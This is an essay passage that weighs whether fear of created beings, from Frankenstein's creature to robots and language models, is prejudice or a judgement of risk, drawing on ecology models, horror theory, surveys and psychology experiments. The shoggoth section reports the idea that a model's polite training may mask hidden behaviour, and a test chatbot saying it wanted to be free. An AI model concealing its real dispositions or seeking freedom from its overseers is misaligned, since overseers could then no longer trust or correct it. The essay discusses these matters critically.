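The case for treating the fear as a judgement of risk rests on Victor's decision to destroy the mate he is making for the creature. When he stops work one evening in Orkney to think about what he is doing, he already knows a good deal about the creature. The creature has confessed to killing William and planting evidence on Justine, a young woman who was then hanged for the murder. He is stronger than any man, can live on a glacier, and has threatened to ruin Victor's life. He has also sworn to take his mate to the wilds of South America and never come near people again. As far as Victor knows, the creature has hurt nobody since.

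The rest of Victor's reasoning is conjecture:

- The mate might be far more malignant than the creature, since Victor cannot tell what her character will be.
- She has not sworn anything, and might refuse to keep a promise that others made before she existed.
- The two might hate each other, and the creature would be angrier than ever if she left him.
- They would have children, and "a race of devils" might threaten the existence of humanity.

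Victor's point about the promise is a good one, because the creature has given his word on behalf of someone who does not exist yet, and he has no way to make her keep it. Victor also doesn't know what her character will be, but that means she might turn out kinder than her mate as well as worse. If the creature is right that misery corrupted him, she would probably start out harmless.

Victor's worry about children assumes that the pair could breed, that their descendants would be malicious, and that people could not defend themselves. He is building the female himself and could presumably make her infertile, but he never considers this. Even so, he is doing something like risk assessment. He thinks about an uncertain but extremely bad outcome, and asks whether he has the right to accept that risk for everyone else to get some peace himself.

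### A model of the creature's descendants

Two scientists later analysed the worry about children mathematically. Nathaniel Dominy, an anthropologist and biologist at Dartmouth College, and Justin Yeakel, an ecologist at the University of California, Merced, published their results as *Frankenstein and the Horrors of Competitive Exclusion* (2017).

Competitive exclusion is the principle that two species with similar needs cannot go on living in the same place. *Competition*, a paper on fruit flies, traces the idea to the ecologist Gause. The better competitor uses more and more of some limited resource because it is more numerous or has a built-in advantage. The other species has to move, change its habits or switch to another resource, or it dies out there, even if the two never fight.

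Dominy and Yeakel used the Lotka-Volterra model of competition, a standard tool in ecology. In a simple version of it, H is the number of humans, C is the number of creatures, and K is the number of either that the land can support by itself:

Growth of H = r_H × H × (1 − (H + aC) / K)

Growth of C = r_C × C × (1 − (C + bH) / K)

The two r's are the species' growth rates when they have plenty of room. The number a measures how much one extra creature slows human population growth compared with one extra human, and b measures how much one extra human slows the creatures' population growth compared with one extra creature. If a and b are both zero, neither species affects the other, and each grows until it reaches K.

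To see which population survives, suppose the creatures have filled the land and only a few humans are left. C is then about equal to K, so the humans' bracket is about 1 − a. If a is greater than 1, this is negative and the humans dwindle. Now suppose humans have filled the land and only one pair of creatures exists. The creatures' bracket is about 1 − b, so they multiply if b is less than 1. The creatures therefore replace the humans when a is above 1 and b is below 1.

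*Synthetic Ecosystems*, a review of artificial ecological communities, describes two other possible outcomes. The species can coexist if each limits its own growth more than the other's, meaning a and b are both below 1. If both are above 1, the winner depends on the starting numbers, and a single pair would lose to the whole human population.

Collins's article about the study, *Victor Frankenstein*, reports that Dominy and Yeakel assumed the creatures would grow somewhat faster than humans, because they are hardier, and would harm humans more than humans harmed them. Smithsonian Magazine gives the creatures' growth rate as 1.5 times the human rate, based partly on the creature's recovery from the gunshot. The study used human population densities from 1816.

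Humans could die out as early as the year 6006 if the creatures stayed in Europe, according to Collins. Smithsonian Magazine gives 4,188 years, which is the same date when counted from the novel's publication in 1818. Humans would die out sooner if the pair went to South America. Dartmouth's *New Horrors in Frankenstein* (2016) quotes Dominy's estimate for a founding pair, "as little as 4,000 years", and describes South America as the worst case.

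In the model, humans slow the creatures' early growth, and South America had fewer humans. The creatures would fill the continent quickly and then spread back to Europe in large numbers. The creature offers to go to South America as a concession, and Victor makes exile a condition of his consent, but it would have made things worse.

The process takes thousands of years mostly because it starts with two individuals, who would have to double their numbers about 29 times to reach a billion. If both species bred twice as fast, humans would be gone in half the time. But in the simple version above, the growth rates do not affect which species wins. That depends on a and b, and the novel contains very little evidence about them.

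The creature tells Victor, "My food is not that of man", and says that he can live on acorns and berries. If that were true of all his descendants, they would take little from humans, and a might be well below 1. But he found some travellers' roasted offal tastier than berries, devoured a shepherd's bread, cheese and milk, and later stole a loaf. His recovery from the gunshot is also doubtful evidence of unusual hardiness, since his shoulder took weeks to heal and a strong man might have recovered too.

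The paper's abstract, which appears in Dartmouth's *Professor Dominy’s new paper* (2016), claims that Victor's reasoning "has empirical justification" and that his decision was "prudent". The word "empirical" seems too strong, because nobody has data on these creatures, and Dartmouth's news release calls the study "merely a thought experiment". The model shows that Victor's fear is coherent and the conditions under which it would come true, but not how likely that is. The humans in the model also never notice what is happening, although they would have thousands of years to reach an agreement with the creatures or fight them.

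None of the terms in the equations represents malice. Victor feared a race of devils, but gentle creatures would replace humans just as surely if a and b had the right values. So this danger does not depend on the creatures being wicked, or on anyone believing that they are.

This kind of argument can also serve prejudice. Nativists have long claimed that immigrants will outbreed and replace the people who already live in a country, and the claim has the same form as Victor's. But members of two human groups have the same needs, and an extra person in one group takes up as much room as an extra person in the other. Both a and b are therefore 1, and the equations allow the groups to live side by side in any proportion. They also have children together, which the model leaves out. The nativist's argument fails because it relies on the wrong values for a and b, whereas Victor does not know the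 values for his case.

### Allport's test applied to Victor

Allport's test is whether a person can give up a belief in response to new knowledge. Victor's behaviour changes a good deal during the novel, so it helps to consider it in order.

When the creature approaches him in the Alps, Victor tells him to go away and refuses to listen. He relents partly because he suspects the creature of killing William and wants to know whether he did it. After hearing the whole story, Victor feels pity, but it turns to horror whenever he looks at "the filthy mass that moved and talked". He tries to suppress the horror because he does not think his own lack of sympathy gives him a right to deny the creature some happiness. He considers the creature's early kindness, the cruelty he met with from others and his threats, and agrees to make him a mate. A strongly prejudiced person would not usually resist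 his own revulsion and consider the creature's case in this way.

In Orkney, Victor changes his mind again. He has learned nothing new about the creature, but he now considers what he had overlooked, that the mate might have a will of her own and that the pair might have children. That is a legitimate reason to reverse a decision, and up to this point he passes the test.

Then Victor looks up and sees the creature grinning at the window. He sees the "utmost extent of malice and treachery" in the creature's face and, with what he calls a sensation of madness, tears the unfinished body to pieces. But the creature had said he would watch the work anxiously, and he may have been grinning with joy. Victor takes the creature's ugliness as evidence that he is planning harm. When they meet later that night, Victor swears never to make another being "equal in deformity and wickedness", although deformity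 is not dangerous to anyone.

By his own account, Victor fails the test over the following days: "I banished from my mind every thought that could lead to a different conclusion."

Victor had some reason to close the question. He had given in the first time partly because of the creature's threats, and someone dealing with a blackmailer may sensibly decide once and refuse to discuss it again. That justifies refusing to negotiate, but he could still have considered the alternatives by himself, including a mate who could not have children.

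So Victor's judgement, which he is at first willing to revise, becomes a prejudice. His reasons for stopping work on the mate are no weaker once he stops examining them, and she still has not agreed to anything. Those reasons seem good enough to justify refusing to create her on the terms the creature offered, since Victor could not count on being able to undo her creation. They do not show that human extinction was likely, or that he should have offered the creature nothing.

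### How hostility produces the danger

Victor's decision also led to more murders, though he made it partly because he believed the creature to be murderous. The creature had followed him across Europe for most of a year, waiting for him to keep his promise, and had killed no one in that time. After refusing, Victor expected the creature to take revenge and wondered who the next victim would be, but he put out of his mind the thought that he could still prevent it. The creature strangled Clerval soon afterwards.

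From the time the creature first walked into a village, people believed that he was dangerous and hurt him, which gave him a motive to hurt them. "Shall I not then hate them who abhor me?" he asks Victor. The exploited workers in *R.U.R.* revolt for a similar reason.

This is a problem for the debunking argument, which needs the cause of the fear to be unconnected with its truth. Here, prejudice causes the fear, and people then act on it in ways that help to make it true. The villagers had no good reason to fear the creature when they threw stones at him. If they had heard a year later that he was coming back, they would have had an excellent reason to fear him, through their own fault.

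Mistreatment does not explain everything the creature does. Plenty of people suffer as much without killing a child, and he chose William because the boy was a Frankenstein. Kindness would not have removed every danger either. If the De Lacys had taken the creature in, he would probably not have wanted revenge, and William might have lived. But competition for land and food does not depend on anyone's feelings. The kindest thing Victor could have done was to give the creature a family, which would have reduced the danger of revenge but created the danger of competition that Dominy and Yeakel modelled.

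## Three kinds of fear of the unknown

The old shepherd who runs from Frankenstein's creature has never met anything like him, cannot tell whether the creature is a living man or a dead one, and does not know what the creature will do. Each of these can cause a different fear, and different things would relieve each one, though people would call any of them a fear of the unknown.

Unfamiliarity means that the person has never encountered the thing they fear. Category confusion means that the thing seems to belong to two categories that exclude each other, such as the living and the dead. Uncertainty about risk means that the person does not know how likely harm is, and perhaps nobody does.

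Each can occur without the others. A child who refuses her first mango is facing something unfamiliar, but her parents know what it is and that it is safe. A night nurse who has worked next to a lifelike training mannequin for ten years knows it cannot hurt her, but may still dislike turning her back on it. A volunteer in a drug trial swallows a white tablet that is easily recognized as an ordinary pill, but nobody yet knows how often it damages the liver.

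The child needs to taste the mango. The hospital could probably help the nurse by painting the mannequin blue. Only the results of the trial can help the volunteer, and they might show that he was right to be nervous.

Saying that people fear created beings only because they are unknown sounds dismissive because we tend to think of cases like the mango. But the drug is also unknown, and most risk assessments start with not knowing the odds.

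### Alive and not alive

In *The Nature of Horror*, the philosopher Noël Carroll (1987) asks what emotion horror stories are meant to produce. He takes his evidence from the characters, because he thinks audiences are supposed to react to a monster as the characters do. When Victor Frankenstein's creature first moves, Victor is disgusted as well as frightened. Carroll concludes that a horror monster has to seem both threatening and impure, because a monster that was only threatening would produce just fear, and one that was only impure would produce just disgust.

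Carroll takes the idea of impurity from Mary Douglas, whose theory of misfits Morin and Sobchuk found too vague, and makes it a little more definite. For him, a being is impure if it falls between categories, combines contradictory ones, is incomplete or has no form. A werewolf is part man and part wolf, a zombie is both living and dead, and a severed hand is incomplete. Frankenstein's creature is both living and dead, and also a composite of several men. Carroll also lists robots, haunted houses and the malevolent car in Stephen King's *Christine*, because they mix the animate with the inanimate. He calls such monsters "cognitively threatening" because they don't fit what people think they know about nature.

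If Carroll is right, this sort of fear would be a poor guide to danger. He says that category confusion makes us sense impurity without knowing why. Someone who felt this about a robot might sincerely give another reason, such as that the robot is going to attack. Carroll also points out that audiences accept a tottering zombie as unstoppable, though it hardly looks capable of overpowering a six-year-old. His explanation, again from Douglas, is that people credit impure things with special powers. If so, category confusion would make people overestimate a thing's danger as well as dislike it.

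This may not explain the fear of robots. Carroll was writing about fiction and calls his own research "admittedly casual". *Still Two Problematic Theses in Carroll's Account of Horror* argues that many well-known horror stories are counterexamples to his claim that the monsters must disgust us. Robots look like another counterexample. The Terminator's metal skeleton is frightening but not nauseating the way rotting flesh is.

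Category confusion also isn't enough to cause horror, by Carroll's own account. The characters in *Star Wars* treat the furry co-pilot Chewbacca as "just one of the guys", but a creature in the same wolf suit would revolt everybody in the werewolf film *The Howling*. So how people react to a mixture of categories may depend a good deal on what they are used to, which makes category confusion harder to separate from unfamiliarity.

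IAI News' *The Philosophy of Horror*, a later and shorter statement of Carroll's view, starts from the idea that a monster is a being that does not exist according to contemporary science. A machine that could hold a conversation would have met this definition in 1818 but no longer does. A created being therefore stops being a monster once somebody builds one, although people may need some time to adjust their categories. Carroll also thinks that audiences come to horror partly out of curiosity about the unknown, so the same strangeness can apparently attract people as well as repel them.

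### The uncanny valley

In *The Uncanny Valley* (published in Japanese in 1970, with an authorised translation in 2012), the roboticist Masahiro Mori described a related effect as a curve. As robots look more human, people feel more affinity for them, up to a point. When the likeness is close but imperfect, affinity suddenly gives way to eeriness, and this dip in the curve is the uncanny valley. Affinity recovers only when the likeness is nearly complete.

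An industrial robot, with no face or legs, is near the start of the curve, and people feel little for it either way. A toy robot with a face and two arms is halfway up the first slope, and children become attached to it. Mori puts a realistic prosthetic hand near the bottom of the valley. It has wrinkles, veins and fingerprints, but someone who shakes it finds it limp, boneless and cold. Movement makes the effect stronger. At the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka, a robot with 29 pairs of artificial face muscles could smile, but the smile became creepy at half speed.

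Mori had no doubt that the eerie feeling belongs to our instinct for self-preservation, though he admitted that he had not yet thought deeply about why we have it. In his account, a healthy person who dies falls into the uncanny valley, becoming pale, cold and still. In a footnote, he suggested that the feeling protects us from nearby dangers, such as corpses and animals of other species, rather than distant ones, such as windstorms and floods.

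In Mori's examples, eeriness has little to do with danger. People find the harmless prosthetic hand eerie but feel little about the industrial robot, which could crush someone. He advises designers to choose a deliberately nonhuman style instead of aiming for a perfect likeness. A wooden hand by a carver of Buddha statues, for example, has no fingerprints and upsets nobody. A manufacturer could follow this advice and remove all the eeriness from a robot without making it any safer. This fits step 3 of the argument, which says that the fear responds to something other than the facts about danger.

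The uncanny valley covers only part of the fear of created beings. A program that runs in a data centre has no face or hands, so Mori's curve does not apply to it. Mori also distinguishes nearby dangers, such as corpses, from distant ones, such as floods. The danger that Russell describes, a machine with the wrong objective, is more like the distant kind.

Researchers have also struggled to establish when the effect occurs and why. *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses* (Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues, 2015) found the evidence inconsistent, with some support for the idea that mismatched features cause the eeriness. *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2022) examined 468 studies, of which 72 met its criteria, and reported that the field had no consensus on theory or methods.

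One dispute is whether category confusion contributes to the uncanny valley effect. Suppose someone puts realistic human eyes into a plastic doll. The features don't match, but nobody doubts that it is a doll. If an artist instead blends photographs of a doll and a woman, so that every feature is halfway between the two, the features match but it is hard to say what the picture shows. *Reducing consistency in human realism increases the uncanny valley effect* reports experiments in which 548 people classified and rated humans, animals and objects with varying degrees of realism. Inconsistent features made the effect stronger, but uncertainty about the category did not. *Understanding the Uncanny* (2017) concludes instead that unusual features and ambiguous categories both put people off humanlike robots. Carroll could accept either result by saying that a doll with human eyes already mixes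 categories, even if everyone knows it is a doll. That would save his theory but make it harder to test.

### Feeling machines and independent machines

The psychologist Iris Berent applies the idea of category confusion to all robots, including those that look nothing like people. According to Mental Floss' *4 Misconceptions About Robots*, she thinks people divide the world into inanimate objects, which move only when something pushes them, and living agents, which move because they decide to. Robots are hard to place in either group, as were Frankenstein's creature and the golem of Jewish folklore. Berent calls the resulting fears irrational and worries that improbable stories about a robot rebellion distract people from the problems AI actually poses.

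*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough way to check this. Across four experiments, 2,702 participants read descriptions of an AI system as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to feel), both or neither. If category confusion drives the fear, we might expect people to find the sentient AI more threatening than the autonomous one, because feelings are what we least expect of an object.

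Autonomy instead did more than sentience to make AI seem threatening to the participants. Sentience did more to make them attribute a mind to the AI and care about how people treat it, but its effect on perceived threat was inconsistent across the experiments.

This fits risk assessment fairly well. An engineer would also want to know whether a system can act without anyone's approval, since it could do damage before anyone stopped it. But it doesn't rule out Berent's explanation, because an autonomous machine starts moving on its own and so crosses the same line. Pauketat and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that people fear an AI that both thinks and feels more than one that does only one of these. Category confusion would explain that, though such a machine would also be more capable than the others. Reading a paragraph about an imaginary AI system is also very different from meeting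 one.

### The shoggoth

The shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's 1930s pulp fiction, has become a popular image of a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. It is a difficult case because it seems to involve all three kinds of unknown, and because Lovecraft was a racist.

In H. P. Lovecraft's *At the mountains of madness* (1936), an Antarctic expedition discovers a ruined city. The Old Ones, winged, star-headed beings from space, built it. They made shapeless servants called shoggoths, which could grow whatever organs a job required, and controlled them by hypnosis. The shoggoths eventually destroyed the Old Ones and still roam the ruins, imitating their dead masters' voices.

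The essay *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think* defends Lovecraft against careless readers but accepts that he was racist, and quotes his phrase about immigrants, "nameless and unclassified Asian dregs". The word "unclassified" recalls Carroll's account of monsters, as if Lovecraft objected to these people partly because nobody could say what they were.

The explorers in Lovecraft's story are at first afraid of the Old Ones, but as they learn more, the narrator comes to see them as fellow scientists. "Whatever they had been, they were men!" he exclaims. Their wings and star-shaped heads no longer frighten him, so he is not hostile to everything foreign. But the Old Ones were slave owners, and he remains horrified by their slaves, the shoggoths. A reader who knows Lovecraft's views on race has good reason to find this suspicious. The essay offers a different reading, in which the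 shoggoths have no motive for their revolt and are more like a badly calibrated machine that malfunctions, though they are deadly on either reading.

None of this explains why people in AI took up the shoggoth. In *Shoggoth with Smiley Face* (2024), Valentin Goujon and Donato Ricci traced the comparison through 1,271 posts on X and a range of other sources. It was at first only about looks, and goes back to 2015, when a Google program called DeepDream produced images full of eyes and merging animals, and a Reddit user asked whether it had created a shoggoth.

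In late December 2022, a month after the release of ChatGPT, a user called Tetraspace posted a crude drawing of two identical tentacled monsters. One was labelled "GPT-3", after an OpenAI language model trained on a huge amount of text. The other was labelled "GPT-3 + RLHF" and wore a small smiley mask. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind they prefer. The joke was that this training puts a friendly face on the model and leaves the rest unchanged. Tetraspace wanted a visual shorthand for "something inhuman and incomprehensible".

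Unfamiliarity is the least likely explanation of the three, since the people who spread the meme know language models well. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI's research team, was one of them. *RLHF Book* shows shoggoth stickers from a party at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in December 2025. A member of Lightcone, the team that runs the LessWrong forum, commented on the forum's copy of *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think* that his colleagues say "I asked shoggoth" instead of naming the model. They use language models at work every day, and they say this to remember that they are working with "alien entities we don't fundamentally understand or trust".

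The drawing does express category confusion. The body has no definite form, and in a more elaborate version from February 2023 a human face grows out of it, with the smiley attached to the face. But fans of the meme also sell it as soft toys and print it on mugs, and people do not usually buy soft toys of things that disgust them. Some fans use the shoggoth to emphasise what people and machines have in common, so they are probably not trying to mark the machine as an outsider. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, whom Goujon and Ricci quote, wrote of humans and language models that "We're both prediction engines fine-tuned with RLHF".

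That leaves uncertainty about risk, which the mask represents. A model's politeness in conversation shows only how it behaves in conversation, and its developers cannot easily look inside it to see how it would behave elsewhere. Goujon and Ricci connect the meme with this opacity, and RLHF Book says that the meme is now less about RLHF than about how little we understand these models. So the meme seems to use a picture of category confusion to express mainly uncertainty.

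The picture shows a monster behind the mask, but if we don't know what is there, we don't know that it is a monster. An accurate drawing would have a question mark instead.

Belief in the mask can also protect the fear from evidence. In 2023 a test version of Microsoft's Bing search engine told the journalist Kevin Roose that it wanted to be free and alive, and a friend in the industry congratulated him on "glimpsing the shoggoth". Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi retell the story in *Behold the AI shoggoth*. If people treat strange answers as glimpses of the monster and normal answers as its mask, no conversation can count against the monster. Someone who reasons this way fails Allport's test unless they can name other evidence that would change their mind, such as researchers learning to read a model's internal workings and finding nothing there that its polite answers had concealed.

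Farrell and Shalizi think AI is a "familiar-looking monster", and that markets and bureaucracies are much older cousins of language models. They mean the comparison to make the models less mysterious, but it isn't entirely reassuring, because people know from centuries of experience that markets and bureaucracies can do a great deal of harm.

The historian Antoinette Burton (2024), in *The Octopus Is Back*, also doubts that the image is about the unknown. A shoggoth looks a lot like an octopus, which cartoonists have used as a symbol of world domination for about 150 years. In the 1880s they drew one with the head of John Bull, the personification of England, and a colony in the grip of each arm. People who saw that cartoon knew what the British Empire was and feared its power, and Burton wants people to look at AI in the same way. She gives the example of a known harm from a 2023 study,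 in which radiology software referred fewer Black patients for further care than white patients with similar signs of disease. But there is little sign that Tetraspace was thinking of empires.

### When not knowing is a reason to wait

If the worry about AI is mostly uncertainty about risk, we need to know when uncertainty justifies caution. A small calculation helps.

Suppose a company can deploy a system that would bring a gain of 10, while a disaster would bring a loss of 100. The chance of a disaster is 0 if the design is sound and 20% if it is flawed. The engineers think the design is equally likely to be sound or flawed.

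| Choice | If the design is sound | If the design is flawed | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deploy now | 10 | 10 − (20% × 100) = −10 | 0 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Find out first, then choose | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Deploying now and giving up are each worth 0 on average. Finding out first is worth 5, minus any loss from the delay, because the company can then deploy the sound design and drop the flawed one.

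Suppose instead that the engineers know the chance of a disaster is exactly 10%. Deploying is still worth 10 − 10 = 0, so the average risk is the same as before, but there is no point in waiting because there is nothing left to find out. In the first case, the company had a reason to wait because it did not know the odds and could learn them. So somebody who wants to delay a technology because we don't understand it should be able to say how the delay would help us understand it.

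Victor Frankenstein could not find out what the creature's mate would be like without making her, so waiting would not have helped him. He had to choose between going ahead and giving up.

If delay costs the same whatever the company finds, as with engineers' salaries, it is not worthwhile once it costs more than 5. If delay only makes the eventual gain smaller, the company loses by waiting only when the design is sound, which is half the time. Waiting is then worthwhile until the whole gain of 10 is gone.

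Tests are usually imperfect, which makes waiting less valuable, and a test that is right only half the time is worth nothing. Suppose the test is right three times out of four. If the design passes, there is still a one in four chance that it is flawed, so deploying is worth (0.75 × 10) − (0.25 × 10) = 5. If it fails, the company is better off not deploying. The design will pass half the time, so the test is worth 2.5, and the company should pay no more than that for it.

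Waiting also becomes less valuable as the evidence comes in. Once the engineers are 95% sure the design is sound, deploying at once is worth (0.95 × 10) − (0.05 × 10) = 9. Removing the last doubt would raise this to 9.5. Somebody who still insists on more tests as firmly as at the beginning does not seem to be responding to the results.

But this depends heavily on how bad the disaster would be. If it would cause a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, a flawed design is worth 10 − 200 = −190. Deploying with 95% confidence is then worth 9.5 − 9.5 = 0, so waiting for certainty is better if the delay loses less than 9.5. If the disaster would cause a loss of only 40, even the flawed design is worth 10 − 8 = 2. The company should then deploy it whatever the test results, so it has no reason to run the tests.

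People who think AI could kill everyone have a much larger disaster in mind than people who are thinking of faulty chatbots, so the two groups could agree about the odds and still disagree about whether to wait. Assuming a very large disaster is open to abuse, because if the disaster is big enough, any remaining doubt would justify waiting forever. Someone who argues this way should expect questions about where the doubt comes from.

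The example also assumes that the company has to deploy everywhere or nowhere. If it can give the system to a few customers and withdraw it at the first sign of trouble, it can learn without waiting, as long as that sign comes before the disaster. And if a competitor is about to release the same flawed design anyway, waiting won't prevent much harm.

### Whether people who know more fear less

If the fear of AI came mainly from unfamiliarity, it should fade as people get to know AI. Among the American public, it seems to have grown instead, at least for a while. Pauketat and colleagues cite a nationally representative 2021 survey in which 51% of adults thought AI might harm them personally and 69% thought it might harm people in the United States. These worries had increased by 2023, although ChatGPT had come out in between and many people had tried a language model for the first time.

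This is some evidence against the view that people only need to get to know the technology to fear it less. It doesn't refute that view, because the systems also became more capable, so there was more to be afraid of, and warnings about them were widespread in the news.

*AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, cites a YouGov survey from the same period in which 46% of 20,810 American adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Younger people seemed more concerned than older people. Younger people probably also use AI more, so if the fear came from unfamiliarity, we would expect them to be less concerned.

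The post also quotes a news report about a study by Ezra Karger of the Chicago Federal Reserve and Philip Tetlock of the University of Pennsylvania. They asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong track records in prediction, how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined such a catastrophe as an event that fewer than 5,000 humans survive. The median AI expert said 3.9% and the median superforecaster said 0.38%.

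The people who knew the technology best gave a figure about ten times as high as the superforecasters did, which is hard to explain if ignorance of AI causes the fear. But superforecasters know how often dramatic predictions fail, and an AI expert may not. The comparison is between two kinds of knowledge, and it doesn't show which is more useful for a question like this. The figures also predate most of the systems people use today.

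The public's 46% cannot be compared directly with the 3.9%, because the two numbers measure different things. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone could reasonably be very concerned. Pauketat and colleagues cite a finding that looks more comparable, that 48% of American adults in 2023 agreed that AI is a likely cause of human extinction. But this is ambiguous, because some of them may have meant that extinction is likely, and others that AI would be a likely cause if it happened.

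The groups may also differ because of how people came to be in them. The news report suggests that AI experts may have chosen their field because they believed it was important, so they would have thought AI was powerful before they knew much about it. People who expect AI to end in disaster, on the other hand, may decide not to help build it. Experts who work for AI companies also have a commercial interest, but it is not obvious which way it pushes them, because talk of enormous power may impress investors while talk of catastrophe may lead to regulation.

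Superforecasters have less money at stake, but they earned their reputation on questions whose answers could be checked, and nobody has a track record on forecasts for the year 2100. Members of the public are not self-selected for an interest in AI, but many have jobs that AI might take, which gives them a reason to dislike it whether or not it could kill people.

The post also reports a rumour that Karger and Tetlock ran the exercise on four large risks (AI, nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and carbon dioxide), and that AI was the only one on which long discussion did not bring the two groups together. If the rumour is true, the arguments may have failed to move the experts because they were attached to their fear, or the superforecasters because they were attached to their calm, since Allport's test applies to favourable prejudgements as well. Another possibility is that the arguments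 contained too little that either group could check.

An experiment could avoid the problem of selection. A researcher could teach a random half of a large group how language models work and what safety tests have found, and measure everyone's fear before and after. If the fear comes from unfamiliarity, the course should reduce it whatever the tests found. If it is a judgement of risk, hearing about good results should reduce it and hearing about bad results should increase it.

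## What experiments show about prejudice against robots and AI

Psychologists have run several experiments relevant to step 2 of the argument, the claim that people fear created beings because these beings seem like outsiders or are unfamiliar. Many of the experiments treat robots as an outgroup, a group that a person does not count as their own, and borrow ideas from research on prejudice between human groups.

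### Threats to safety and threats to identity

One of these ideas is intergroup threat theory, which explains hostility to an outgroup by the threats that people think it poses. A realistic threat endangers safety, jobs or resources, while an identity threat (also called a symbolic threat) endangers a group's distinctness or standing. People in a small town who resent newcomers because rents have gone up perceive a realistic threat, while those who resent them because the bakery now has signs in another language perceive an identity threat.

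AI can seem to pose both realistic and symbolic threats. For Pauketat and colleagues, possible realistic threats include those to jobs, energy and human existence, and possible symbolic threats include those to human uniqueness and values. An illustrator may worry that a program will take her clients, and may also hate that it does in a second what took her ten years to learn.

The word "realistic" is a little misleading, because it describes what is at stake, not whether the danger is real. Spying, which Robert Prager's killers accused him of, counts as a realistic threat whether or not the accusation is true. An identity threat can also be accurate. If machines learn to write good string quartets, humans will no longer be the only ones who can. The theory therefore does not separate prejudice from judgement, but it does help with interpreting surveys. Someone who calls a robot "threatening"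 may mean that it could injure people, which a safety cage would address, or that it makes people feel less special.

### The same photograph with two labels

People often have a good reason to prefer humans to robots, because today's robots are worse at many things. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, tried to remove this reason by asking about imaginary robots that nobody could tell apart from humans. They call the tendency to treat such a robot worse than an equally capable human, because it is not human, "anti-robot speciesism". The term comes from research on animals, where speciesism means giving a creature less moral weight because of its species.

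In Study 1, 204 people watched a video of a very lifelike robot head and then saw one photograph. Some saw a human. Others saw one of the same photographs, but the researchers told them it showed an advanced humanoid robot. The rest saw an actual robot of the kind that falls into the uncanny valley. Everyone then rated how creeped out, uneasy and unnerved they would feel. On a scale where 10 is the most comfortable, the humans scored 7.01, the same humans labelled as robots 5.67, and the actual robots 4.30.

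The faces were the same, so they cannot explain the drop from 7.01 to 5.67. This is good evidence that merely believing something is a robot makes people less comfortable with it. But people can also infer other things from the label. If the woman behind a counter is a machine, a company built her, someone may be able to read whatever she records, and she can pass as human without customers noticing. A cautious customer could mind any of these without minding that she isn't human.

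To find the reason, De Freitas and colleagues showed 301 people an employee at a pharmacy in Study 2. Participants expected to be much more comfortable with her if she was human (9.11) than if she was a robot (5.35). They also rated the human 8.60 out of 10 for having consciousness and a soul, and the robot 1.68. In Study 3, the researchers said that the robot would be "completely indistinguishable from humans in every way". Participants still gave it only 1.72 for consciousness, a soul, empathy and the ability to experience meaning, compared with 7.01 for the human.

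The paper concludes that people deny robots human abilities "as it suits them". That seems too harsh a reading of these two studies. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine that behaved exactly like a person would be conscious, and nobody knows how to check for a soul, so people who doubt that a robot has consciousness or a soul are not ignoring a fact. These doubts also explain little of why some people are more comfortable with robots than others. Among people who rated a robot in Study 2, the correlation between comfort and ratings of these qualities was 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in comfort.

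Study 4 is more informative because the researchers changed what people believed. They showed each of 200 people one of two videos, in which a professor argued that robots could, or could not, have conscious minds. Participants wrote down why the arguments were probably true and then saw a picture of Erica, a real humanoid robot. These are their average ratings out of 10.

| What participants rated | After the video against robot minds | After the video for robot minds |
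| --- | --- | --- |
| Comfort in a shop with robot staff | 3.88 | 5.11 |
| Comfort in a restaurant with robot staff | 3.71 | 5.19 |
| Interest in a robot companion | 1.87 | 3.50 |
| Threat to human distinctness | 4.08 | 5.06 |
| Threat to human safety | 4.33 | 4.21 |
| Threat to human jobs | 6.35 | 6.09 |

The differences in the last two rows are small enough to be chance. The other four are not.

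Comfort and identity threat went up together. If people were uneasy around robots mainly because robots blur the line between humans and machines, an argument that blurs it further should have made them more uneasy. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people's liking for robots with minds outweighs the threat to human distinctness. If they are right, identity threat does not explain the discomfort well, at least in shops and restaurants.

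People also changed their attitudes when they heard an argument, which counts in their favour under Allport's test. This evidence is not very strong, since writing out the reasons for a view tends to make people agree with it, and the researchers measured attitudes only once, soon after the video. Still, the participants do not seem as stubborn as step 3 requires. Both groups rated the threat to jobs highest of the three, and Klass found the same danger in the old robot stories.

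In Study 5, the researchers measured speciesism as a trait by asking people how far they agreed with statements such as "Morally, robots will always count for less than humans". Two days later, they asked the same people to rate a shop's employee. Among the 610 people in the final sample, the human employee scored 6.44 and the robot 5.67. The gap appeared only among people who were high in speciesism, about 65% of the sample.

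The scale measures attitudes to robots, so this result shows that people who think robots matter less are also less keen on robot shop staff, much as people who dislike dogs probably avoid cafés that allow them. It doesn't show where either attitude comes from, so it doesn't prove that prejudice causes the discomfort. A third group first rated the employee as a human, then learned that she was a robot and rated her again. They lowered their rating to 5.53 whether or not they were high in speciesism. De Freitas and colleagues think they may have felt deceived, and a customer misled by a shop has reason to complain.

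The best evidence of prejudice comes from Study 6, on exploitation. All 519 participants read about a robot that was physically and mentally indistinguishable from a human. Some also read that people sent these robots into radioactive mines, where the radiation would kill them. On scales of 0 to 100, the mining robots scored 40 for the ability to understand harm, compared with 47 for robots whose work was not mentioned. Moral concern for the mining robots was 35, compared with 51 for the others. Robots that would die of ordinary wear scored about the same as robots whose work was not mentioned, so the thought of a robot dying did not by itself lower the scores.

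The researchers had told participants that the robots were mentally the same as humans, so participants had little reason to assume that a sensible manufacturer would leave the capacity for suffering out of a mining robot. It seems more likely that they thought less of the robots' minds because this made the mines easier to accept, as slave owners did with the people they enslaved. Gaines and Reed accused Allport of neglecting this kind of motivated prejudice. But it is hardly fear, since the robots in the story were going to die and nothing suggested that they might harm anyone.

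### Comfort is not the same as safety

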